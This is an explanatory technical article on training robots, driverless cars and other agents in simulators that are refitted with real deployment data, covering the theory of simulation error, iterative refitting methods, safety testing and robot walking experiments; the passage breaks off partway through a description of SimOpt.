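# Training agents in simulators that are corrected with real-world data

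## How the training loop works

Robots, driverless cars and language-model assistants can learn much of what they do in a simulator, a program that predicts what the agent would observe after each of its actions. Training in a simulator is cheap and fast, and crashes there don't injure anyone. But every simulator makes some wrong predictions, so developers collect records of the agent's real use, called deployment data, and adjust the simulator until its predictions match them. This step is called recalibration or, usually in robotics, system identification. Developers then train the agent again, adding rare and dangerous situations based on the records.

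### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, usually a neural network with parameters that training can adjust. A reward is a number that scores how well things are going. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of the company's introduction to the field, calls this total reward the return.

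Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calculates that with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the quicker policy scores higher.

A rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish. It might be eight seconds of traffic for a car, or one attempt at a task for a language-model agent. According to *Key Terminology*, a glossary for NVIDIA's training software, the software first sets up an isolated session, the model then works and uses tools until it is done, and a checking step finally turns the result into a reward.

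A simulator is useful for training only if policies that do well in it also do well in the real world. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) define the performance gap as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J(π) is the expected return of a policy π. They use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulator and the real world. Below, "sim-to-real gap" always means the performance gap. The distinction matters because a simulator with clearly imperfect physics can still train a good policy, provided the policy does not depend on the parts that are wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies (simulator exploitation), and that running such a policy on a real machine can be dangerous.

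### The inner and the outer cycle

Training consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, the simulator presents a situation, the policy acts, and the simulator computes what happens next. These steps repeat until the rollout ends, and a critic scores the result. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to high scores more likely, and the next rollout begins. This loop uses no real-world data, so however long it runs, it can only find policies that are good as measured by this simulator and this critic.

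"Critic" here means an automatic evaluator that determines what counts as good driving. It may be a line of code that subtracts points for a collision, or a large model that judges whether a lane change was considerate. The word has a different meaning in the actor-critic methods of reinforcement learning, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. There, the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned estimate of future reward, used to make the learning signal less noisy. If the evaluator rewards the wrong behavior, even an accurate estimate of future reward won't correct the mistake.

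The outer cycle is where reality comes in:

1. Developers deploy the policy.
2. Sensors and logs record what the agent observed, what it did and what happened next.
3. Engineers recalibrate the simulator against those records.
4. They generate edge cases, meaning rare situations in which the agent is likely to fail or failure would be costly. *CriticalScenes* (2026), for instance, turns ordinary driving recordings into scenes with another vehicle on a collision course, and pairs them with examples of how to avoid the crash.
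5. The policy trains again in the inner cycle, now in the corrected simulator and with the new cases.
6. Engineers test it, preferably on situations that they kept out of training.
7. If it passes, they deploy it, and recording starts over.

Richard Sutton's Dyna used this idea as early as 1991. It fitted a model to an agent's real experience and used simulated steps from that model as extra training data while the agent went on acting. The robotics recipe of Aljalbout and colleagues also ends with adjusting the simulator based on real performance and retraining. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the driverless-taxi company Waymo describes its inner and outer learning loops.

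In step 2, the half-trained policy determines what data is collected next, as Murphy notes of alternating between fitting a model and improving a policy. This is a major advantage of the loop because it concentrates the data on situations the policy actually reaches, but it also makes what the simulator can learn depend on how the policy behaves.

### Replay and closed-loop simulation

The easiest way to surround a simulated car with realistic traffic is to replay a recording, with every other vehicle following its recorded path whatever the car under test does. This works as long as the car does what the recording vehicle did. If it brakes two seconds earlier, a van behind it may drive through it. In closed-loop simulation, the van's driver reacts to the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replay to stepping into a video in which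 the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions".

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on 2,636 scenes from real driving logs. It gave the recorded car a different but feasible path, with another turn, a shifted lane position or a changed speed, while everyone else moved as recorded. At least one collision followed in 83.46% of the scenes, and the time to a collision fell below half a second in 98.14%. The benchmark used scenes where the new path would put pressure on other drivers, so these are not rates for ordinary traffic. It also required that the other drivers could avoid the conflict by behaving reasonably. A policy trained on such replays would therefore be penalized for crashes that attentive drivers would have prevented, and might learn to stick to the recorded path.

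Some tests fall between the extremes. In the first version of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark that *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews, the policy plans once from recorded observations, and the test simulates that plan for a few seconds. The second version adds a follow-up stage with synthetic observations that depend on what the policy did in the first stage. Another benchmark, Bench2Drive, is by contrast fully reactive. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the camera views respond to the car's movements, but the other vehicles repeat their logged movements.

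Replay is still useful for testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calls reactive traffic essential for training but tests against replay, because badly simulated drivers would distort the score of the model under test. In replay, however, the other vehicles do not react to the car. Open-loop evaluation, which takes fewer resources, compares the path that the policy plans from a recorded situation with the path that the expert driver took, without letting the policy drive. As *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, open-loop scores measure how a policy does in situations that an expert driver reached, while closed-loop scores measure how it does in situations that its own driving led to. The two kinds of score do not always rank policies alike. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work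 by Waymo researchers in which closed-loop failures fell in a regular mathematical relation to better open-loop scores within one family of network designs, but the relation did not hold across families.

### Hand-built simulators, world models and two uses for both

Engineers build some simulators by hand from physical laws or program code. These simulators have relatively few parameters, which represent physical properties such as mass or friction, so a few measurements can correct them, and the correction carries over to untested speeds. But adjusting the parameters cannot add effects that the equations omit. Aljalbout and colleagues list common omissions: simulated robot limbs do not bend, simulated motors respond instantly, and simulators rarely model the battery, even though a drop in its voltage weakens every joint.

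A world model is a simulator learned from data, usually a neural network that predicts the next observation from earlier observations and the agent's action. It can capture effects that no engineer wrote down. Waymo (2026) uses one to ask "what if" questions, such as whether its car could safely have kept driving where it yielded. NVIDIA's world model, OmniDreams, generates photorealistic sensor views in response to a driving policy. The weakness of world models is that their data may not include the situations the policy will meet. Models in the style of Dyna, for example, typically learn to reproduce only transitions from states the agent has already visited (*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Many roboticists combine learning with a hand-built simulator by training a network to predict only the simulator's errors, such as the aerodynamic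 forces on a fast drone that the standard equations miss.

Either kind can serve two different purposes, and *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (Nan Jiang, 2025) argues that much confused debate comes from mixing them up. A "digital twin" trains the policy that will run in the real system, so it must be a close replica. A "vibe simulator" only helps developers find out whether a method works at all, including how to collect data, which algorithm to run and how to evaluate the outcome. They then discard the policy trained in simulation and run the same method on real data. Jiang once proposed a simulator for a wireless-network project, and a colleague objected that modelling how radio beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself. The colleague was thinking of a digital twin, but Jiang had only meant a simple simulator for testing methods.

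A sandbox and a twin also treat real-world limits differently. If engineers can only study old logs of the real network and never experiment on it, a sandbox has to impose the same restriction, whereas a twin is meant to remove it. The loop described above needs a twin because errors in the simulator can carry over into the deployed policy. Many experiments on such loops, however, use a second simulator in place of the real world. Like a sandbox, these experiments test the method, but they don't show whether the policy would work on a real road.

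### A braking car, worked through

Take a hand-built simulator of a car that brakes fully on a level road. Friction between tyres and road limits the braking force to μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the car's mass and g = 9.81 m/s². The car has kinetic energy ½mv² to lose, so it stops after a distance

d = v² / (2μg).

With a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), the simulated car stops in 225 / 15.7, or about 14.3 m. A policy rewarded for progress and penalized for collisions will learn to brake as late as that short distance allows.

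Suppose the cars then go into service, and their logs show that full stops from 15 m/s on wet roads take about 22.9 m. Solving the formula for friction gives μ = v² / (2gd) = 225 / (2 × 9.81 × 22.9), or about 0.5. The engineers keep 0.8 for dry roads and enter 0.5 for wet ones. With many recorded stops, they would choose the value that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and measured distances.

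For a car braking from 15 m/s, the old simulator predicts a safe stop before any obstacle between 14.3 and 22.9 m away, while the refitted one predicts a collision. A pedestrian 18 m ahead in rain is therefore a useful edge case for training. At the old friction value of 0.8, the car stops with 3.7 m to spare. At the new value of 0.5, it hits the pedestrian at √(225 − 2 × 0.5 × 9.81 × 18), or almost 7 m/s (25 km/h). The critic now gives this rollout a very low score, and after many like it the policy learns to slow down in rain. If the car can detect obstacles only 18 m ahead, it must stay below about 13.3 m/s to stop in time.

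This refit assumes that friction was the parameter with the wrong value. *Safe Driving Distance and Speed for Collision Avoidance in Connected Vehicles* (Elsagheer Mohamed, Alshalfan and colleagues, 2022) uses a fuller formula that also accounts for the distance covered before the brakes engage and the slope of the road. A braking delay of 0.57 seconds with friction still at 0.8 would also produce a stop of 22.9 m from 15 m/s. Stops from a second speed would show which explanation is right, because stopping from 10 m/s would take 10.2 m with low friction and 12.1 m with the delay. The friction value can also reflect the condition of the tyres. In the same paper, worn tyres lengthen a 60 m braking distance to 90 m, and bald ones to 115 m.

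The problem is worse if the fleet never drives in rain. All its records then come from dry roads, so the refit returns 0.8 with high confidence, but the wet-road value is still a guess. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 0.3 to 0.9 for the maximum friction of a wet road, and more driving on dry roads does not narrow it. Over that range, a car braking from 15 m/s stops in 12.7 to 38.2 m, and the pedestrian at 18 m is safe only if friction exceeds 0.64.

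Driving in the rain may not be enough to find the maximum available friction either. In a simulation by Sullivan and colleagues, an estimator that followed a driver's ordinary use of the pedals soon found the friction in use at each moment, but not the maximum, because gentle driving never comes near it. They propose having the car occasionally apply extra torque to its wheels while still following the driver's commands.

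### Which evidence answers which question

In the car example, theory can bound how far a policy's real return may fall below its simulated return if the friction value is off by a given amount. Such bounds hold only under their assumptions, which usually include good coverage. A controlled experiment can test whether the refit helps by training one policy with it and another without it, keeping everything else the same. If the experiment uses a second simulator in place of the real world, it shows only whether the refit helps in that simulator.

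To check whether the corrected simulator matches real roads, testers must run the same policy through the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on a wet test track, then compare the results. These paired tests are the only direct measure of the sim-to-real gap, but they are limited to the manoeuvres that the testers thought of and could afford to stage.

Studies of feedback effects follow the loop over several rounds, because a single round of testing would not reveal them. For example, once the policy brakes early and gently in rain, the fleet records fewer hard stops on wet roads, so the next refit of the simulator has less data on them than the last. Company reports can show that a loop runs at scale and what safety record the deployed agents have. They seldom isolate the effect of any one step, because a company that recalibrates its simulator has often changed its sensors, maps and policy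 in the same year.

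## What theory says about refitting a simulator

### The simulation lemma

Small errors in a simulator's predictions of single steps can add up to a large error in its forecast of a whole rollout. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how large that error can get. It concerns one fixed policy that runs in two worlds with the same states and actions, the real one and the simulated one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

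|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

V is the policy's expected discounted return from a given starting state in the real world, and V̂ is the same quantity in the simulator. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with discount factor γ no return can exceed V_max = 1/(1 − γ). ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of a single step. ε_T is the largest error in predicting the next state, measured as an L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state. An L1 distance of 0.01 means the simulator puts 0.5% of the probability on the wrong next states, because misplaced probability adds to the sum twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess.

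With γ = 0.99, V_max is 100. If the rewards are exact and ε_T is 0.01, the bound is γ ε_T V_max / (2(1 − γ)) = 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 / 0.02 = 49.5. If a simulator misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step, its estimate of a policy's value might therefore be off by about half of the scale. A reward error of 0.01 per step would add at most 1, because a wrong reward affects the score of only one step, while a wrong transition can affect every step after it.

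The figure of 49.5 is a worst case, in which the error is at its maximum in every state and always replaces the best possible future with the worst one, and the agent never recovers. Lobel and Parr construct a pair of worlds that behaves this way. In one, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, so its return is 100. In the other, it slips with probability 0.005 per step into a state with no reward and no exit, and its return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or 66.9. A simulator that omits a rare, irreparable breakdown would be wrong in this way. Most errors are milder. If a simulated car ends up a few centimetres off its true position, the policy steers it back.

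Even for this pair, the gap is only 33.1. Lobel and Parr prove that no two worlds with the same one-step errors can differ by more than

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The original lemma's bound is too large because it adds new error at every step, even for probability that earlier errors have already misplaced. At ε_T = 0.03, the bound is 148.5, which is more than the maximum possible return, while the exact formula gives 59.8.

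In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) prove that the bound also holds if the largest error in any state is replaced by the average error over the states that the policy visits in the real world. If a driving simulator has an L1 error of 0.01 on wet roads and none elsewhere, and a tenth of the policy's discounted steps are on wet roads, the bound falls from 49.5 to 4.95. Whether a simulator is accurate enough therefore depends on which states the policy visits.

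### Reward errors and transition errors

A loop with a learned critic has two things to fit, the simulator's transitions and the critic's rewards, and data for each cost money. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the two errors for systems without randomness:

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + [γ L_r(1 + L_π) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f(1 + L_π)))] · ε_dyn.

J and Ĵ are the policy's real and simulated returns, ε_rew is the largest reward error, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted and a true next state. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much the outputs of the dynamics, the reward and the policy can change when their inputs change slightly. The bound requires γ L_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1. With γ at 0.99, the gap between two rollouts that start slightly apart may grow by no more than about 1% per step. Driving violates this near a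 collision, because a centimetre's difference in a car's position can determine whether it hits something, and so greatly change where it is a second later.

Timor and colleagues use the bound to divide a data budget between transition samples and reward samples. If both errors fall as a power of the number of samples, the best ratio of transition samples to reward samples rises with the relative price of a reward label and with the bracketed coefficient. They also show that if random errors in the rewards average zero, the basic policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE remains correct on average, and more rollouts reduce the added noise. Many cheap, noisy scores may therefore be worth buying, unless they share a systematic bias, which averaging cannot remove.

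The bound held in all 525 test configurations. Its median overshoot was about 29 times the actual gap on one benchmark and 286 times on the other, though at least one configuration on each came within 0.1% of the bound. Such bounds are poor forecasts of the sim-to-real gap and are more useful for showing which quantities matter.

### Why fitting once is risky

The simulation lemma applies to a policy fixed in advance. Training instead picks the policy with the highest simulated return. This choice can be wrong because the simulator may underestimate the return of the policy that is really best, overestimate the return of the chosen policy, or both. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss in real return is at most the sum of these two errors, which doubles the bound (to 66.2 in the example above). The overestimate is simulator exploitation. Among policies that are equally good in reality,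 training tends to select those whose returns the simulator overestimates.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how this depends on the data. Their "batch" method fits a simulator once. It samples states and actions from an exploration distribution ν, such as the behaviour of a human expert, and records what the real system does next. It then fits the model that best predicts these records and computes a policy π̂ that does well in that model. Ross and Bagnell count costs instead of rewards, so a lower J is better. For every rival policy π′ they prove

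J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + ½ (c(π̂) + c(π′)) · H · ε.

Here ε_oc is how much π′ outperforms π̂ inside the model, which is zero if the planner works perfectly. ε is the model's average L1 error on the exploration data. The factor H = γC/(1 − γ)² converts one-step errors into errors in total cost, where C is the range of possible costs per step. With γ at 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 9,900.

The remaining term, c(π), is the coverage constant. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π visits a state-action pair to how often ν samples it. If both constants are 1 and ε is 0.01, the last term is 99, twice the 49.5 from before. If a policy spends 5% of its steps braking hard on wet roads but only 0.1% of the data come from such situations, its coverage constant is at least 50. The model's average error along the policy's rollouts could then be 50 times its average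 error on the data, or more if other situations are even rarer in the data.

No method can avoid c(π′), because none can be expected to match a policy that spends its time where there are no data. The problem is c(π̂), which is unknown before the fit and which Ross and Bagnell expect to be large in practice. If the model overestimates the cost in a thinly sampled region, the new policy will avoid that region and at worst miss an opportunity. If the model underestimates the cost, planning will favor policies that enter the region. The overly high wet-road friction value in the braking example was an error of this second kind.

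Sampling every state and action equally often would cap the constant, but the cap grows with the number of states and actions. Such sampling also requires the ability to put the real system into any state on demand. If the learner can only restart the system and follow an existing policy, c(π̂) has no upper limit, and the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the existing one. More data of the same kind cannot remove error caused by effects the model class omits.

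### Refitting on the policy's own data

Ross and Bagnell's remedy extends DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), a method for imitating experts, to the fitting of simulators. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute a policy that does well in the current model.
2. Collect real transitions, half of them from ν and half from running this policy.
3. Add them to all earlier data and refit the model to everything.

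At the end, the learner keeps the best policy of the sequence, or picks one of them at random for each rollout. Either choice satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + c(π′) · H · (ε_model + ε_regret),

where ε_oc is now an average over the rounds. The constant c(π̂) has gone. The proof needs the model's error in two places, where the rival policy goes and where the learner's own policy goes. Half of the data measure the second error directly, and the other half measure the first up to the factor c(π′). ε_model is the error that the best single model in the class makes on the collected data. ε_regret is how much worse the successive models did than that best one, and suitable fitting algorithms drive it to zero over the rounds.

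The guarantee is "agnostic", meaning that it holds even if no model in the class is correct. Either the method finds a good policy, or no available model fits the collected data well, in which case the training error stays high and the engineers know they need a richer model. With the batch method, the training error can be low even when the policy fails, so engineers can't rely on it as a warning.

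The method needs an exploration distribution that covers what good policies do, a planner that works well on average, and permission to run every intermediate policy on the real system, including the bad early ones. The last policy has a guarantee only if the sequence of policies converges. In the experiments, it usually did as well as the best policy in the sequence.

In those experiments, a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls replaced the real system. The learner fitted linear models and had to hover for 20 seconds in strong random disturbances or fly four full circles with the nose pointing at the centre. It collected 5,000 transitions for plain hovering, 10,000 for hovering with a control delay that its models could not represent, and 50,000 for the circles. Ross and Bagnell tried three exploration distributions (states near the desired path, an expert controller,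 and the same expert with added noise) and repeated everything 20 times. The iterative method ended with good performance under all three and eventually hovered better than the expert. In each hovering task, the batch method did well under only one distribution.

An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used expert data only in the first round and then relied on the learner's own flights. Its performance improved at first and then plateaued. This supports the even split, since a model fitted mostly to the learner's own flights can fit the few records of better flying poorly.

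### Simulator learning as a game

The iterative method waits for each new policy to run into the simulator's errors. Dann and colleagues look for those errors deliberately. They treat simulator learning as a game in which one player picks the simulator M̂ and the other picks the policy π whose simulated return is furthest from its return in the real world M:

min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|.

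A simulator can give every policy the right return without meeting the usual aim of accurate prediction. For example, a robot may be in a room where a television shows static that has no bearing on its task. A simulator that ignores the screen predicts the robot's observations badly but still gives every policy the right return. A model of limited capacity that is trained to predict the static may get the robot's own movements wrong.

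Searching through all policies is impractical, so Dann and colleagues use one-step errors to bound the game's worst gap over all policies. They measure these errors by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the predicted probability must move to match the real distribution. The worst gap is at most γ L κ times the average one-step error on the data, where L limits how fast the value changes between nearby states. κ is again a coverage constant, the largest ratio between any policy's visits and the data. They count discounted visits instead of shares of visits, so κ is at least 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in the running example. The bound gives no guarantee if some policy reaches states that the data never include.

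To find those states, they define a second reinforcement-learning problem, the Error-MDP. It has the same states, actions and real transitions as the original task, but the reward for each step is the simulator's error on that step. They prove that the worst gap in the original game is at most γL times the best return in this new problem. They call the relation a duality, but the theorem is only a one-sided bound. A policy that collects many prediction errors can still have an accurate simulated return, because the errors may cancel or may not affect the task. The Error-MDP makes it possible to use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for states where the simulator is inaccurate.

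The resulting method alternates between training three networks. A discriminator learns to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones, which gives an estimate of the simulator's error. Dann and colleagues call it a critic, but it evaluates the simulator, not the agent. The simulator learns to make its transitions harder to distinguish from real ones. A data-collection policy learns to reach places where the estimated error is large, and the real transitions it collects are used in the next round. In practice this policy also gets some reward for the actual task, because otherwise it might collect most of its data on chaotic but irrelevant motion, such as the tumbling of a robot that has already fallen over.

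Dann and colleagues tested prediction error on five control tasks, from a pendulum to a running robot. The initial data contained too few transitions from sensitive regions such as ground contacts and joint limits. In those regions, a standard model's error was 1.55 to 2.20 times as large as the method's. Averaged over all regions, the error fell in four tasks but rose for the pendulum, from 0.055 to 0.076, because the method had shifted capacity to the sensitive regions. The standard model was trained only on the initial data, so this test cannot show how much of the improvement came from choosing the new data cleverly and how much came from having any new data from those regions.

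In a second, more informative experiment, both methods took a million steps in the environment that served as reality, which was again a physics simulator. The rival method used a policy that only sought reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely in the finished simulators. Policies from their simulator came close to the best possible real return in all four tasks, while those from the rival simulator failed in three. Their final simulator was an ordinary maximum-likelihood model fitted to the data that the game had collected, so the gain seems to come more from the choice of data than from the fitting method.

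### Penalties for uncertain predictions

The alternative is to leave the simulator's errors in place and keep the policy away from them. Developers fit several models to the same data and, during training, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the models disagree, because disagreement is a sign of uncertainty. MOPO and MOReL, two algorithms from 2020, apply penalties of this kind when the learner cannot collect more data.

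The simulation lemma shows why this can work. If the penalty at each step is at least γ V_max/2 times the true L1 error, the penalized simulated return can never exceed the real return, so the agent no longer benefits from exploiting an error. In the running example, however, an L1 error of 0.01 requires a penalty of 0.495 per step, about half the largest possible reward. A penalty that large would rule out much harmless behaviour, but a smaller one would lose the guarantee. Disagreement can also miss errors that all the models share. For example, models fitted to dry-road data may all extrapolate to wet roads in the same wrong way.

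Dann and colleagues call such penalties passive because they lead the agent to avoid uncertain regions instead of gathering data there. This is a drawback only if the developer can gather data safely.

*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from real transitions and uses simulated ones only to reduce noise. For an estimate X from real data and its simulated counterpart Y, it computes X − λ(Y − E[Y]), where E[Y] is the long-run average of Y and λ is a weight. The subtracted term averages to zero, so an inaccurate simulator does not bias the result. If X and Y tend to be above or below their averages at the same time, the noise shrinks. On simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat the usual practice of mixing real and simulated data. But it needs real data throughout, and it assumes that the learner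 knows how much more often each state and action occurs in reality than in simulation.

### Testing a policy before it runs

A simulator that understates danger is the worst case for safety. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) allow the simulator to be wrong by any amount and instead test safety before deployment. Their method, Dejavu, starts with a policy that already operates safely and a log of its rollouts. A candidate trained in simulation can replace that policy only after passing a test on the log. The test reweights the recorded rollouts, so a sequence of actions that the candidate would choose twice as often as the current policy counts double. This gives an estimate of the candidate's real-world safety cost, with an upper confidence bound that stays valid however often developers check it. They deploy the candidate once the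 bound falls below the cost limit.

Each test uses up part of a fixed error allowance. In the experiments, the chance that any policy in an unlimited series of deployments would exceed the limit was at most 10%. This guarantee holds even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator produces candidates that need more real data to pass or that never pass.

Tangri and Calliess paired three simulated "production" tasks with deliberately optimistic training simulators and ran each combination 20 times. Dejavu kept to its guarantee in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. One of those methods, SPiDR, penalizes disagreement between randomized simulators. It also stayed safe, but Tangri and Calliess had to tune its penalty for each production environment. A method that learned directly in production earned the most reward but often broke the limit.

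The test works only for candidates fairly close to the current policy, because a log contains no evidence about actions that the current policy never takes. The log used for the test must also not have been used in the candidate's training. A loop that recalibrates its simulator with deployment data would therefore have to set some of that data aside for testing.

### When the real system changes

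A simulator that once fitted perfectly can become wrong when the world changes. In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study the example of a retailer who simulates demand to decide how much stock to order, while demand drifts for reasons that the records do not show. If a shop sells out, the retailer learns that every item sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. Refitting on such data does not change the simulator's old estimate for larger orders. Parikh and colleagues call this lock-in. If a larger, untried order becomes a little more profitable each week, the weekly loss from not placing it grows, and the total loss grows with the square of the time, however often the retailer refits.

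This result assumes that the simulator is fitted separately for each action. A model with more structure, such as a demand curve, can predict the outcome of a large order from data on small ones, but the accuracy of that prediction depends on the accuracy of the curve.

Ordinary refitting is enough if a change shows up in the normal records and has stopped. Trying other actions is worthwhile when the records cannot reveal the change or when refitting lags behind a continuing drift. But every detection method loses money if nothing has changed, because it tries inferior actions. Parikh and colleagues therefore favour randomized experiments on a sample of shops for a fixed period, with a cap on the simulated loss. The real loss can exceed the cap by an amount that depends on the simulator's errors. In their simulation of vending machines, no strategy gained more than a few percent when stocking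 mistakes were cheap. When mistakes were expensive, ordinary refitting did best if a hidden shift in demand affected only a few machines, and experiments did best in most scenarios if it affected many.

### Assumptions that real loops break

All the guarantees above, except the one from Parikh and colleagues, assume that the real system stays the same. But in driving, tyres wear, cities rebuild junctions, and people change their behaviour in response to the agent. After such changes, refitting on all the data collected so far, as Ross and Bagnell's method requires, mixes current records with outdated ones.

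The guarantees also assume that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Deployment data contain sensor readings, and two identical camera images may come from roads with different friction. The same action can then have different consequences depending on how the car got there, so no table of next-state probabilities for each image can be right for every policy.

Coverage is even harder to achieve, because operators of driverless cars cannot order hard braking on wet public roads and would be unlikely to let a policy that seeks out prediction errors drive in traffic. Dann and colleagues list their approach's reliance on choosing freely where to sample as a limitation. The records may also be less independent than they look. Parikh and colleagues give the example of two shops with the same customers, where a sell-out at one raises sales at the other. Cars from one fleet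 pose a similar problem when they meet in the same traffic jam.

Developers also can't calculate the one-step error from a log, because a log records only one next state for each action, while the L1 distance compares whole distributions. Ross and Bagnell instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which a model reduces by assigning higher probability to what happened. The L1 error is at most the square root of twice this divergence, so guaranteeing an L1 error of at most 0.01 requires a divergence of at most 0.00005. A divergence that small is hard to verify, because the loss that developers can measure also includes the real system's randomness. For simulators that generate video, a slight but consistent difference in pixel noise can push the L1 distance near its maximum of 2 without changing the policy's actions.

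Finally, Ross and Bagnell assume that the cost of each action is known. In most loops that companies and researchers run, a critic has to estimate it. More rollouts will not average out the critic's systematic errors, as Timor and colleagues show for biased rewards.

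## Robot experiments with refitted simulators

Ross and Bagnell tested their method of repeated refitting on a simulated helicopter. Nobody knows the true dynamics of a physical robot, so only experiments can show whether the method works on one. In the experiments below, robots usually perform better after their simulator is refitted. But each refit also comes with new real-world data and more training, and either could help even if the simulator became no more accurate.

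To test whether the refit itself helped, experimenters can give a second policy the same real data and leave its simulator unchanged. To test whether it matters that the data come from the current policy, as the theory predicts, they can refit two copies of the simulator on equal amounts of data, one on rollouts of the improved policy and one on rollouts of the old policy. Few studies have made either comparison on a physical robot.

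### Correcting the simulated robot's actions

In *Humanoid Robots Learning to Walk Faster* (2013), Farchy, Barrett and colleagues ran an early version of the loop, which they called grounded simulation learning. Their robot was the Nao, a humanoid a little over half a metre tall, and its gait depended on 17 numbers, such as the duration of a pair of steps. An optimizer tried 150 sets of these numbers at a time in a physics simulator, then looked for better sets near the most successful ones. It readily exploited the simulator's errors. The simulated joints had no friction and hardly any limit on torque, so the optimizer found gaits that moved the joints faster than the real motors could. The real robot also fell more often than the simulated one.

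To correct the simulator, Farchy and colleagues had the robot walk for ten minutes and recorded about 12,000 examples of joint angles, joint commands and the angles the joints reached a moment later. They fitted a model to these examples and used its predictions to change how the simulated joints responded to commands. They then optimized the gait in the corrected simulator and timed the best candidates on the real robot, averaging five walks of about 2.4 m each. After each round, an expert chose which gait parameters the optimizer should concentrate on next. Four rounds raised the robot's speed by 26.7%, from 11.9 to about 15 cm/s. The expert's choices contributed to this gain, so it does not isolate the effect of the corrected simulator.

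Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, removed the expert. They also dropped the assumption that a simulated joint instantly reaches whatever angle the policy commands. Their method learns two models. The first, f, uses data from the real robot to predict what action a would lead to in state s. The second, f_sim⁻¹, uses data from the simulated robot to find the action that would produce a given result in the simulator. During training, the simulator replaces the policy's action a with

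â = α f_sim⁻¹(s, f(s, a)) + (1 − α) a.

Suppose the policy commands a knee angle of 10°, but the real knee would reach only 7° in the available time. If a command of 7.5° brings the simulated knee to 7°, then with α = 1 the simulator executes 7.5° instead, and the simulated robot moves as the real one would. The two learned models add some noise to the robot's movements, so Hanna and Stone set α to the highest value at which the walk stayed stable. The method does not change the simulator's friction coefficients or other physical parameters, because there are too many to fit efficiently.

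Hanna and Stone recommend refitting the simulator after each improvement, because a new gait takes the robot into states that the data may not cover. They started from one of the fastest open-source walks for the Nao and made it 43.27% faster. The original walk took about 20.5 seconds to cover 4 m, so the speed rose from about 20 to 28 cm/s.

The policy trained entirely in simulation. The robot was used to collect data for the correction and to test the finished candidates. Some of the gain may have come from testing several candidates on the robot and keeping the best, which could find a faster walk even with an uncorrected simulator. Hanna and Stone compared their method with an uncorrected simulator and with one that added random noise to the actions. They used Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, in place of the robot for this comparison, because a physical robot cannot go through enough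 trials.

### Domain randomization and SimOpt

In domain randomization, developers instead train the policy in many versions of the simulator, with different masses, frictions or object positions, hoping the real world will resemble one of them. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) explains that developers use randomization to get a policy that is robust in any environment, and grounding to get the best performance in one particular environment.

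Choosing how widely to randomize a simulator is difficult. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer while varying the sideways position of the cabinet. The policy learned the task when the standard deviation was 2 cm. As they raised it towards 10 cm, the arm behaved more cautiously, reaching the handle but not opening the drawer. In a peg-in-hole task, a wide range produced many simulations in which the peg was too large for the hole. Randomization is not always necessary. *Learning to Walk without Dynamics Randomization* reports that policies trained without it transferred directly to Cassie, a two-legged robot, and could walk at 2.6 m/s.

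Chebotar and colleagues developed SimOpt, which starts with a narrow range and uses real rollouts to move it. Each round has five steps:

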